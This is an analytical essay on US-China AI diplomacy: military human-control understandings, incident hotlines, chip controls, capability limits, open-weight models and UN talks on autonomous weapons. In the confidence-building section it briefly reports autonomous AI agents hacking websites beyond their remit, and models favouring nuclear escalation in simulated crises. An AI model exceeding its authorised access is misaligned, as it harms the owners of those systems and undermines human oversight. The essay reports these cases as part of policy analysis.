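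VOA noted that no written statement released after the meeting contained the understanding. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), comes closest to describing it. In it, Xi tells Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. But the account presents this as Xi's statement alone, with no reply from Trump, and does not mention military operations. The difference calls for some caution about Bessent's version, because in September the White House had reported an agreement, only about vocabulary, that Beijing would not confirm.

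The broadest of the understandings is so far known only from one official's spoken summary, though a fuller text may still come. The dialogue's next session was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site UDN, but neither government appears to have published a result by early December. In Shenzhen the presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, and Xi was expected in Miami in December for the G20 summit.

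### Why the nuclear statement needed no bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the Lima statement was never an exchange. Each government thought it wise, for its own reasons, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and neither's decision depended on the other accepting the same rule. The two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it, which would make the statement a case of parallel restraint.

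The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, two years before the Lima understanding and without asking China for anything in return. In the 1980s, Soviet engineers designed Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. They considered making it fully automatic but left the final decision to officers in a bunker, although no agreement required them to. A government that lets a machine start a nuclear war gives up control over the most important decision it could face and bears the consequences if the machine is wrong, so it has little reason to take that risk merely because a rival has.

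The two governments do make conditional agreements when they want to. China has suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The tariff truce between the countries expires on 10 January, so Beijing can let the suspension lapse a little over two weeks later if the truce collapses. The Lima statement has no expiry date and no provision for a breach by either side.

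MacCarthy and Schonander want the new dialogue to work like the Lima statement. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Neither country would test its models, adopt a safety protocol or slow its development only because the other had promised to. Each would explain how it handles a danger that both recognise, such as AI-assisted hacking or help with biological weapons, and the other could copy whatever seemed useful. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines and restrictions on releasing models until the two sides had built some trust.

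Parallel action has an advantage for rivals who cannot inspect each other. If the United States tests its models for its own benefit, it has no reason to stop just because China does not test its own. But parallel action cannot resolve a prisoner's dilemma, where neither side would restrain itself alone.

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, accepts that the Lima statement was sensible but doubts it can serve as a model. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, calls nuclear use "likely a class of one", the only military field in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. He also expects China to refuse any limit that would hold back its AI development while it believes it can catch up. In his view, Beijing would regard such a limit as a form of arms control, which it has long seen as a way for strong powers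 to protect their lead.

McGuire wrote that before the Beijing summit in May. Six months later, Bessent described an understanding that covered every major military operation. Whether this is a counterexample to McGuire's claim depends on what the human has to do. Armies usually plan a major operation over days or weeks, and any government would want its own leaders to decide whether to begin. Requiring a human to make that decision would barely constrain either country, since each would probably do it anyway.

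For individual strikes within an operation, however, an army that waits for an officer's approval may lose the engagement to one that does not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Each army might then keep its officers in the process only if it believed the other was doing so, and it would need some way to check. McGuire's view therefore holds if the Shenzhen understanding covers only the decision to begin an operation. It would be wrong if both countries also accepted the rule for individual strikes, but neither has said so publicly.

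### "Nothing to do with competition"

CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could join China in limiting military AI while trying to win the AI race. He replied that these were very different matters. He said "We must stay ahead" in the race, and that the agreement about human involvement had "nothing to do with competition".

Bessent had a political reason to say the United States gave up nothing in the understanding, since many members of Congress oppose concessions to China. But his description fits the administration's actions. On 30 September, days after the Washington summit, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Trump had told reporters in September that the United States was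 "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to others, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The understanding therefore fits the claim, on the American side, that rivals accept only limits that spare their core programmes. There is less evidence for China. Its latest five-year plan, in which AI is central, calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, but this general ambition shows little about what its armed forces have given up. No known programme in either country has ended or changed because of the understanding.

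Judging from Bessent's summary, the rule's wording appears to treat both countries the same. Its effect depends on how far each military plans to take people out of its decisions, and neither publishes those plans. A strict version would be a greater handicap for whichever military relied more on speed.

The two governments also disagree about what equal treatment means. In September they agreed to build their relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a paid China Daily supplement in the Los Angeles Times, summarises a news briefing at which China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, explained these terms. For Wang, reciprocity means that neither country stands above the other and that each side's concerns receive equal attention. Fairness means that neither seeks "unilateral absolute advantage". He treats reciprocity as equal status and does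 not mention matching one concession to another. His definitions are also hard to reconcile with Bessent's aim of staying ahead, so the shared phrase offers little help in deciding what either country owes the other on AI.

### A strike approved in four seconds

Suppose Chinese and American warships are facing each other during a crisis in the western Pacific. An AI system on one side predicts from radar, satellite and radio data that an enemy destroyer is about to fire, and recommends a missile strike. The officer on duty sees the recommendation with a confidence score of 94 percent and approves it four seconds later. The missile sinks the destroyer, which was only running a drill.

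It is unclear whether this breaks the Shenzhen understanding, partly because Bessent described the rule in more than one way. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", which would include this one. But he also limited the rule to "major" actions and operations. Firing a single missile might not count as major, even though sinking a destroyer could start a war.

If the rule does apply, it is still unclear how much the human must do. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. If one approval is enough, an admiral who authorised the patrol that morning has satisfied the rule, and the system could have fired with no officer present. If each attack needs confirmation, the officer's four-second confirmation satisfies the rule.

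A stricter rule would require the officer to have had a real chance to refuse. Four seconds is long enough to read a score but too short to examine a radar track or ask another ship what it sees. In a fast battle, a system that produces 200 recommendations an hour leaves a single officer at most 18 seconds for each. Liao told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

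The officer's own government could probably work out what happened if the system kept good records, including the time of each approval and the number of refusals. If the officer had approved 600 recommendations that week and refused none, investigators would have reason to doubt that anyone was exercising judgement.

The other government would see only the missile, which would look the same in flight whether the officer had thought for four minutes, clicked after four seconds or been absent. It could ask for the records, but they might reveal how the system finds its targets, and the government that fired would be unlikely to hand them over in a crisis. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported in late November that neither government had publicly explained how it would monitor compliance.

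The rival also has few good responses. It could retaliate for the sinking, but it would have done that even without an understanding about AI. It could protest that no human had really made the decision, but it has no agreed text to cite. Or it could let its own systems fire without approval too. That would expose it to the same accidents, and it would be a poor deterrent because the side that fired first would find the change just as hard to detect.

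The rule could make a crisis harder to calm. The government that sank the destroyer would want to convince its rival that the strike was a mistake, and the most reassuring explanation would be that its system had misread the radar. But if the officer had merely clicked to approve the strike, that explanation would come close to admitting that the machine had made the decision. Officials might prefer to claim that a commander had weighed the evidence and acted deliberately, which would alarm the rival more.

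### Confidence-building without limits

Lonergan (2026), writing in War on the Rocks, judges the September measures as confidence-building measures, a more modest standard than arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce secrecy between rivals and help them communicate. They are useful when both sides want to avoid the same outcome, above all a war that neither intended.

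AI gives rivals new ways to start a war by mistake. Lonergan cites research in which some language models, including one from China's DeepSeek, were more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. She also reports that in the spring of 2026, during American military operations against Iran, Washington and Beijing came close to war over an intelligence report that AI had generated and that turned out to be false. Keeping a human in charge of the final decision would not remove this danger, because a president could still base that decision on false information.

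An incident could also begin outside the armed forces. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if something similar happened to sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as saying that a hotline could be "a step in the right direction". A Chinese specialist quoted by AI Safety in China also warns that others could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack, and favours narrow measures over a sweeping framework.

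The Cold War record is somewhat encouraging. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misunderstandings. In 1987 they added centres for exchanging notifications about nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. But McGuire points out that the hotline came only nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and that Soviet-American nuclear talks had produced nothing substantive before the crisis. China's leaders have had no comparable scare. States can also abandon such measures easily, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

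The US-China channel is still mostly an intention. Bessent said in a November speech that it would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

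Proposals differ on how binding incident reporting between the two countries should be. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, the proposed agenda covers which incidents the countries must report, how fast, and what should follow if one fails to. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel for communication only, with no enforceable commitments and no advantage to either side. A penalty for not reporting might force a government to disclose incidents it would rather suppress. But it would also make every report a potential legal argument, and officials who feared the penalty might delay while they decided whether an event qualified. The voluntary version seems the better place to start, because a country whose AI agents have entered a rival's power grid on their own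 already has an urgent interest in explaining that it did not send them.

Critics object that these understandings constrain neither country. China-US Focus published a version of this argument after the 2024 talks, warning that even matching statements by the two governments would be hard to verify and enforce. The objection is weak against the nuclear statement, since each country has its own reasons to keep that rule, so enforcement would add little. It is much stronger against the Shenzhen understanding, because the two countries have promised either what they would do anyway or something neither can check, depending on how strictly the understanding is read.

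The same article argues that a hotline may have little value because earlier crisis channels between the two countries have worked badly. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Logogram suggests regular exchanges outside emergencies, which might help keep a new channel working.

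The two governments cannot watch each other's targeting systems the way the Soviet and American navies could film each other's manoeuvres, but they could bring their own mistakes to a regular review. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes something close to this, with consultation and review after each incident, and would adapt existing defence channels to handle military AI. Using those channels would include military officers in the talks, which a dialogue led by a Treasury secretary and a vice premier for trade does not guarantee.

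## Chips and the AI gap in US-China talks

No understanding between Washington and Beijing limits how capable either country's AI may become. One obstacle is that the United States is ahead, so a rule that treats both countries alike can still leave China permanently behind. In May 2026, McGuire estimated that China was eight months behind and wrote that AI models were doubling in capability every four months. By those figures, the best American models would be four times as capable as the best Chinese ones.

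There is no agreed scale for AI capability, but suppose the United States is at 100 and China is at 25, and both keep doubling every four months until an agreement stops them. The table shows what each country's level would be after a year. The last column gives the time China would need, at its usual pace, to reach the American level.

| Rule | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
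| No limit | 800 | 200 | 8 months |
| Freeze at today's levels | 100 | 25 | 8 months |
| Common ceiling of 200 | 200 | 200 | none |
| Ratio of 4:1, with the United States capped at 200 | 200 | 50 | 8 months |

Under a freeze, both countries stop advancing today, and the American lead lasts as long as the agreement does. Under a common ceiling of 200, the United States stops after four months, while China continues for another eight and catches up. China gives up nothing in that first year, because it would only have reached 200 anyway, while the United States gives up three-quarters of the capability it would have had.

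The freeze and the ceiling each set the same written rule for both countries, so each government can call the one that suits it fair. An American negotiator can say that a freeze makes both sides stop on the same day, and a Chinese negotiator can say that a ceiling gives both the same maximum.

Fixing the ratio at four to one would not by itself slow either country, since it would stay there without an agreement. The agreement would also need a cap, as the Washington Naval Treaty had. Negotiators could also compromise on two to one, which would shorten the American lead to four months, but they would first have to agree on the present gap. In April 2026, Bessent put the lead at only three to six months, according to Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. In a CBS interview that November, Trump put China a year behind, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads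 On 60 Minutes* (2026). At McGuire's rate of doubling, those estimates imply a ratio between about 1.7 to one and eight to one.

Other measures of the gap differ even more. McGuire expected China to produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Yet in March the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. That figure comes from a Stanford report cited in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. AI negotiators have no common measure like the tonnage that naval negotiators used in 1921.

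### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US-China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to McGuire, the United States sent leading technical experts, who described the gravest risks the two countries shared, and China sent diplomats, who complained about US export controls on AI chips. The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety unless the United States first lifted the controls.

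The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance describes a "constructive" exchange about technological risks, global governance and each side's other concerns. It mentions no refusal, and it links the lack of a second round to Trump's return to office. The accounts are compatible if chips were among China's other concerns, but they differ on who was to blame.

Each government chose delegates who suited its own view of the problem. Engineers should discuss the danger if it comes from the models, but diplomats should if the danger to China is that a rival can cut off its supply of chips. The export controls are themselves a capability limit, an unusual one because the United States imposes it and China bears it. Chinese officials therefore had some reason to ask about this existing limit before discussing new ones.

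### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its export controls in return for stronger Chinese commitments on AI safety. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, urges Washington to reject such a deal, as it did in 2024. Singer also considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

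Singer gives little direct argument for the refusal, but the rest of the article suggests one. Both countries already want to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing powerful models, and China has begun to invest more in safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's. If China will test its models for its own protection, the United States does not need to offer chips in exchange for the tests.

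The timing of the exchange would also favour China. Its companies could use the chips soon after delivery, while American officials would struggle to tell whether a Chinese laboratory was keeping a safety promise. If they found a breach, they could stop further sales but could not recover the chips already delivered.

Some American analysts would still bargain over the chip controls. According to the news site Domino Theory, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations calls them "an act of aggression" and argues that Washington should be willing to compromise on them because they did not prevent China from building powerful AI. But if the controls have done so little to hold China back, lifting them may not be worth much to Beijing.

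Chip sales in 2026 suggest that this is a practical problem. The Commerce Department reportedly approved sales of up to 75,000 Nvidia H200s, which are powerful but not top-tier processors, to each of around ten Chinese companies. Nvidia had delivered none by late May. Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan centre blames the terms, under which the US government would take a share of the revenue and the chips would pass through the United States for testing. Chinese officials feared tampering and hidden backdoors. Chinese companies also had domestic alternatives, which made up more than 41 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025.

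Washington will not sell the chips most likely to tempt Beijing. In September Bessent told a House committee that keeping advanced chips from other countries was "very important", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. After the Shenzhen summit Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling it none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

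Singer would have the two governments compare testing methods instead. They could discuss how to organise red teams, whose members try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. They would withhold prompts that draw out sensitive data, and any specialised biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Bessent's plan for the dialogue is similar. In a November speech, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

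### Widening the lead first

McGuire wants Washington to tighten the controls before it seeks any real limit. His argument has four premises.

1. China's government worries more about falling further behind the United States than about criminals or terrorists misusing AI.
2. As long as it believes it can catch up, and does not fear punishment for cheating, it will not accept or keep a limit that would stop it.
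3. Chinese companies depend on American computing power, which they buy, rent through the cloud or obtain through smugglers. Closing those routes could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.
4. A China that far behind would see American AI as a grave threat, so it would value an agreement that restrained the United States even modestly. It would also comply, because it would fear that superior American models would help to expose a breach and punish it.

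McGuire concludes that the United States should apply "maximum pressure" on chips and limit any dialogue to safety. He rejects letting China catch up and trusting its goodwill, and he also rejects waiting for an AI disaster that would frighten Beijing into cooperating.

The American accounts of Geneva support the first two premises. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan, disputes part of the third in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Cai argues that years of controls have not stopped Chinese models from approaching the frontier, and cites Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. McGuire could reply that the controls had loopholes. Cai concedes that K3 still trailed the best American models and that further restrictions would raise Chinese costs in the short term. Cai expects the restrictions to push China towards substitutes over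 a longer period, though success is not guaranteed.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. McGuire writes that an agreement today would be impossible to verify, so he is relying on better AI to solve that problem. A wider gap would also make the terms harder to settle. At his rate of doubling, a 24-month lead would make American models 64 times as capable as Chinese ones. A freeze would then leave China much further behind than a freeze today would. A common ceiling would require the United States to stop advancing for two years while China caught up.

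Anthropic also favours tighter controls, and Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, makes a related objection to its position. Domino Theory quotes him as saying that Anthropic has not explained how deeper talks on safety could survive "sharper competitive denial". He expects technical discussions to become harder if Washington treats Chinese progress as theft. A country has little to gain from signing an agreement if it expects its rival to keep it behind either way.

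McGuire does have a precedent in Japan, which accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 because it feared an open race, but Japan received American concessions in return. McGuire also assumes that the United States would accept modest limits on its own AI once its lead was secure. This is in effect a fifth premise, and it is hard to reconcile with Trump's remark in September that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to others.

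The case for a US lead in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) does not depend on China signing anything. According to Domino Theory's summary, the company argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush out products and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. On this view, a lead would give the United States time for safety work, though it would still have to use the time that way. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in controls on its Chinese competitors.

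McGuire thinks China would reject meaningful limits on its own AI, but Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, believe China strongly favours AI arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. They also expect it to cheat. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a country that is behind has good reason both to refuse a freeze and to welcome a ceiling it has not yet reached.

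### How Chinese writers see the limits

China's suspicion that arms control serves the stronger power comes partly from Soviet history. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists believe the Soviet Union's concessions in arms talks with the United States contributed to its decline.

Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at Carnegie, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner. Zhao connects this to the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century, in which foreign powers used military superiority to make China open its ports, surrender territory and exempt their citizens from Chinese law. Those treaties have made officials wary of any deal that might slow China's development or keep it in second place, and a freeze would do both.

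Scholars in China describe the chip controls in similar terms. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) writes that China sees them as an effort to contain its AI industry, preserve American hegemony and deny China a "legitimate right to technological progress". Cai argues that the Biden administration set out to control whatever determines how capable Chinese AI can become, from chip design to memory. Officials called the policy "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies, but in Cai's account it kept expanding to cover more of them.

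If Washington can keep adding restrictions whenever it likes, Beijing cannot know how much relief it will get for a concession on safety, which would also undermine a bargain. Xiao therefore suggests that each side define the areas where it will not cooperate and then stop expanding them, which would leave room to exchange safety principles and practices in other areas.

China does not reject limits in general. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition" among countries and called for robust rules under the United Nations. The Economist reports that Chinese diplomats have raised the idea of a pause. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told the magazine that such concerns are a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad". But Beijing could also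 want a pause out of self-interest. If it expects the American lead to grow, freezing that lead at eight months would be better for China than falling further behind.

Before the September talks, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian set two conditions, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The two countries had to jointly distinguish real security threats from "mere technological competition", and the United States had to prove that its own companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. The account's post described American proposals for control as an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies.

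*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has already met most of the second condition. The Trump administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and persuaded OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. This is good evidence that Washington will restrain its own companies, but weaker evidence of equal rules, because Beijing cannot read the administration's secret framework for reviewing models.

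### Open-weight models

The same secret framework exempts open-weight Chinese models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and run. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American laboratories keep their best models closed. A rule about releasing weights would therefore burden the two industries very differently, even if it named neither country.

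In May, Bessent announced the aim of keeping advanced models away from non-state actors. Applied strictly, it would restrict Chinese companies more than American ones, although it sounds equally useful to both governments. It would forbid publishing any advanced model's weights, because criminals can download them as easily as universities can. American laboratories could still sell access through their own servers, but Chinese companies would lose the method they use to win customers abroad. Cai believes that Washington most fears a worldwide contest built on open models.

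Chinese commentators tend to see American warnings about Chinese AI models as trade policy. Experts interviewed by People's Daily Online called the warnings "old wine in a new bottle", a revival of the China threat narrative to protect American dominance. Cai thinks Washington could exclude the models without announcing a ban, by blacklisting their developers, discouraging American companies from hosting them and raising the legal risks of using them.

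The administration considered acting against Chinese open models after the release of Kimi K3, but American technology companies objected and it had not acted by September. Bessent told Congress that he wanted more open models because he did not want a few large laboratories to control the industry. The pressure on Beijing has so far been milder than Chinese writers feared, partly because American businesses also use the Chinese models.

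Open models still pose a real security problem. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that once people have downloaded a model, its developer has little power to control or withdraw it. China's own rules also leave a gap, because they apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China, and releasing weights may not clearly count as a service. A rule that applied to any open model, American or Chinese, that reached a set level of danger in testing would be harder to dismiss as a trade weapon, though it would still burden China more than the United States.

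### "The Chinese won't pause"

On 8 September 2026, while the two governments were preparing their dialogue, Bessent rejected a pause in AI development. The Center for American Progress quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that he also said "nothing would matter" if China pulled ahead in AI.

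Trump made a similar argument on CBS in November. According to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he said he did not mind guardrails but did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position", and he claimed that "China has no guardrails". That claim is wrong. Zhao notes that providers of public AI services in China may have to pass security assessments and file with regulators before launch, and that regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms. Neither China nor the United States has a rule that places an independent evaluator inside a laboratory during training.

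Bessent's sentence sounds like conditional restraint, since it implies that the United States might pause if China did. The Center for American Progress notes that it can also be read more pessimistically, as a sign that Washington would not pause in any case. A pause that both countries kept would preserve the American lead he calls essential, so if China's refusal were the only obstacle, he would have good reason to offer one and let Beijing turn it down. He may doubt that anyone could check Chinese compliance, or he may want the lead to grow, but his public remarks do not make clear which.

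No Chinese statement exactly matches Bessent's. On 14 September a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the American calls to slow frontier development. A spokesman replied that threat narratives and confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI, but took no position on slowing down. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, came closer to a refusal when he told a conference in Malaysia that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". But Gao was rejecting American supremacy, which a limit on both countries would also prevent.

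The Center for American Progress proposes that the United States and China both publish their latest research on keeping AI under human control. It argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build the American methods into their open models. People around the world, including Americans, would then download those models. The think tank limits its proposal to safety research and would keep other American technology protected.

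## Rules for autonomous weapons at the UN and the military AI summits

The United States and China also take part in a much larger negotiation. For more than a decade, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, have met at the UN in Geneva to discuss weapons that attack without a person approving the target. A separate series of summits on military AI began in The Hague in 2023, but neither process has produced a binding limit.

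### What makes a weapon autonomous

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The Turkish broadcaster A News explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if its pilot chooses the target. Autonomous weapons also don't need AI. Since the 1980s, warships have carried radar-guided guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly.

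A drone that needs its operator's approval to fire and one that does not may have the same airframe, camera and warhead. The difference can be a software setting that a crew changes between flights, so an inspector who counted every drone in an arsenal would learn little about how the army used them. A treaty could nominally limit capability by banning the manufacture of autonomous weapons, but the parties would still have to check software that anyone can copy or alter in minutes. Most proposals therefore set behavioural limits, which concern what a commander must decide before an attack, how long and how widely a weapon may search, and whether someone can stop it.

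### The Geneva conference of November 2026

In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, after the United States and Russia had weakened the draft. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that a majority supported the draft but that the two countries proposed late changes and deletions. Their diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. They removed a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack, and another that the weapons behave predictably and reliably. The final text still treated human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law.

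It also no longer refers to the design and development of autonomous weapons. This directly affects core programmes, because a rule that covers only use lets a state build and test any autonomous weapon.

In November the parties held a review conference, which meets every few years and can set the direction of the talks. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. They wanted a treaty within a year, while the United States proposed spending five years agreeing on the mandate for negotiations, according to RBC-Ukraine, which cited The Guardian. Around 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, Khaama Press reported. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations.

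The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The verb was part of the compromise. The conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate".

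The CCW works by consensus, so one government can block what the other 127 want. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes that any deal is therefore likely to be limited to what every government will accept. Russia did most of the blocking in November. Diplomats accused it of stalling in bad faith but said the American delegates had sought a text everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's report. The United States objected to the kind of rule under discussion and wants something closer to guidelines, because it holds that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, already covers these weapons. Le Poidevin reported that Russia, India and Turkey agree.

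Consensus appeals to a government that will restrain itself only if its rivals do, because no text can be adopted unless those rivals accept its wording. Each state still decides afterwards whether to ratify. But consensus also lets the rivals block any text. Governments that wanted to ban cluster munitions faced the same problem and concluded a treaty outside the CCW in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

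China's position in November differed from the American and Russian ones. Antena 3 lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. It lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the arms developers that preferred a non-binding agreement, but it also puts European and NATO states in general in the first group, so its lists overlap. China's openness to a ban is consistent with its earlier proposals, which define the forbidden weapon very narrowly.

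### What the major powers' definitions leave out

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides these weapons into "unacceptable" systems, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable system has five traits:

1. It is lethal, meaning that it carries a sufficient lethal payload.
2. It operates without human intervention or control during the entire task.
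3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond what people expected.

China calls for a legal ban on weapons with all five traits. When Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality at a 2022 meeting, the Chinese delegation insisted that the traits must be taken together (Acheson 2022, *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*). A designer could therefore avoid the ban by removing any one of them.

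An army might send a drone to search ten square kilometres for tanks and attack those it recognises without human approval, with an officer able to recall it at any time. The Chinese ban would not apply to this drone because the officer can stop it and it attacks only tanks, even though it is lethal and chooses its own targets. A weapon that met all five conditions would be of little use to any army, because it would fire on its owner's troops as readily as on the enemy's and its owner could not switch it off. Killing without regard to target is also already illegal.

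China's conditions for acceptable systems are more demanding. These weapons must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with humanitarian law. A missile that picks its own target and cannot be recalled would not meet these conditions, but it would not count as unacceptable either if it could tell a tank from a bus. The paper also lets each country decide how to regulate acceptable systems, so these stricter conditions would depend on national rules.

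As a precedent for banning a weapon that hardly anyone wants, China cites the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed weapons designed to blind people permanently before any army had used them widely. A similar ban on machines that nobody can stop might be worth having, since it would be easier to agree on now than after someone had built one. But it would be a shallow agreement, as Downs and colleagues use the term, because it would change little of what states planned to do.

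The United States does the reverse, combining a broad definition with a flexible rule. Under a 2023 Pentagon directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That covers the tank-hunting drone, but the directive does not forbid such weapons. It requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the mission. A reviewer might decide that an officer exercises enough judgment over the drone by choosing the search area, restricting the targets to tanks and setting a time limit.

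In June 2026 Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, but it had not released a new version by late September. It had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes the revision, which anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. The reference to adversaries makes US limits depend on what rivals do, as an arms treaty would, but here the United States might loosen its own limits because its rivals are advancing.

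In a 2024 submission to the UN, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions "without any involvement of the operator". The tank-hunting drone might fall outside this definition for two reasons, since an officer can recall it and a drone that explodes on impact could count as ordnance. Russia also asked states not to single out existing highly automated systems for restrictions. It objected to sorting weapons into "good" and "bad", which is roughly what China proposes, and considered it premature even to discuss "rules of behaviour".

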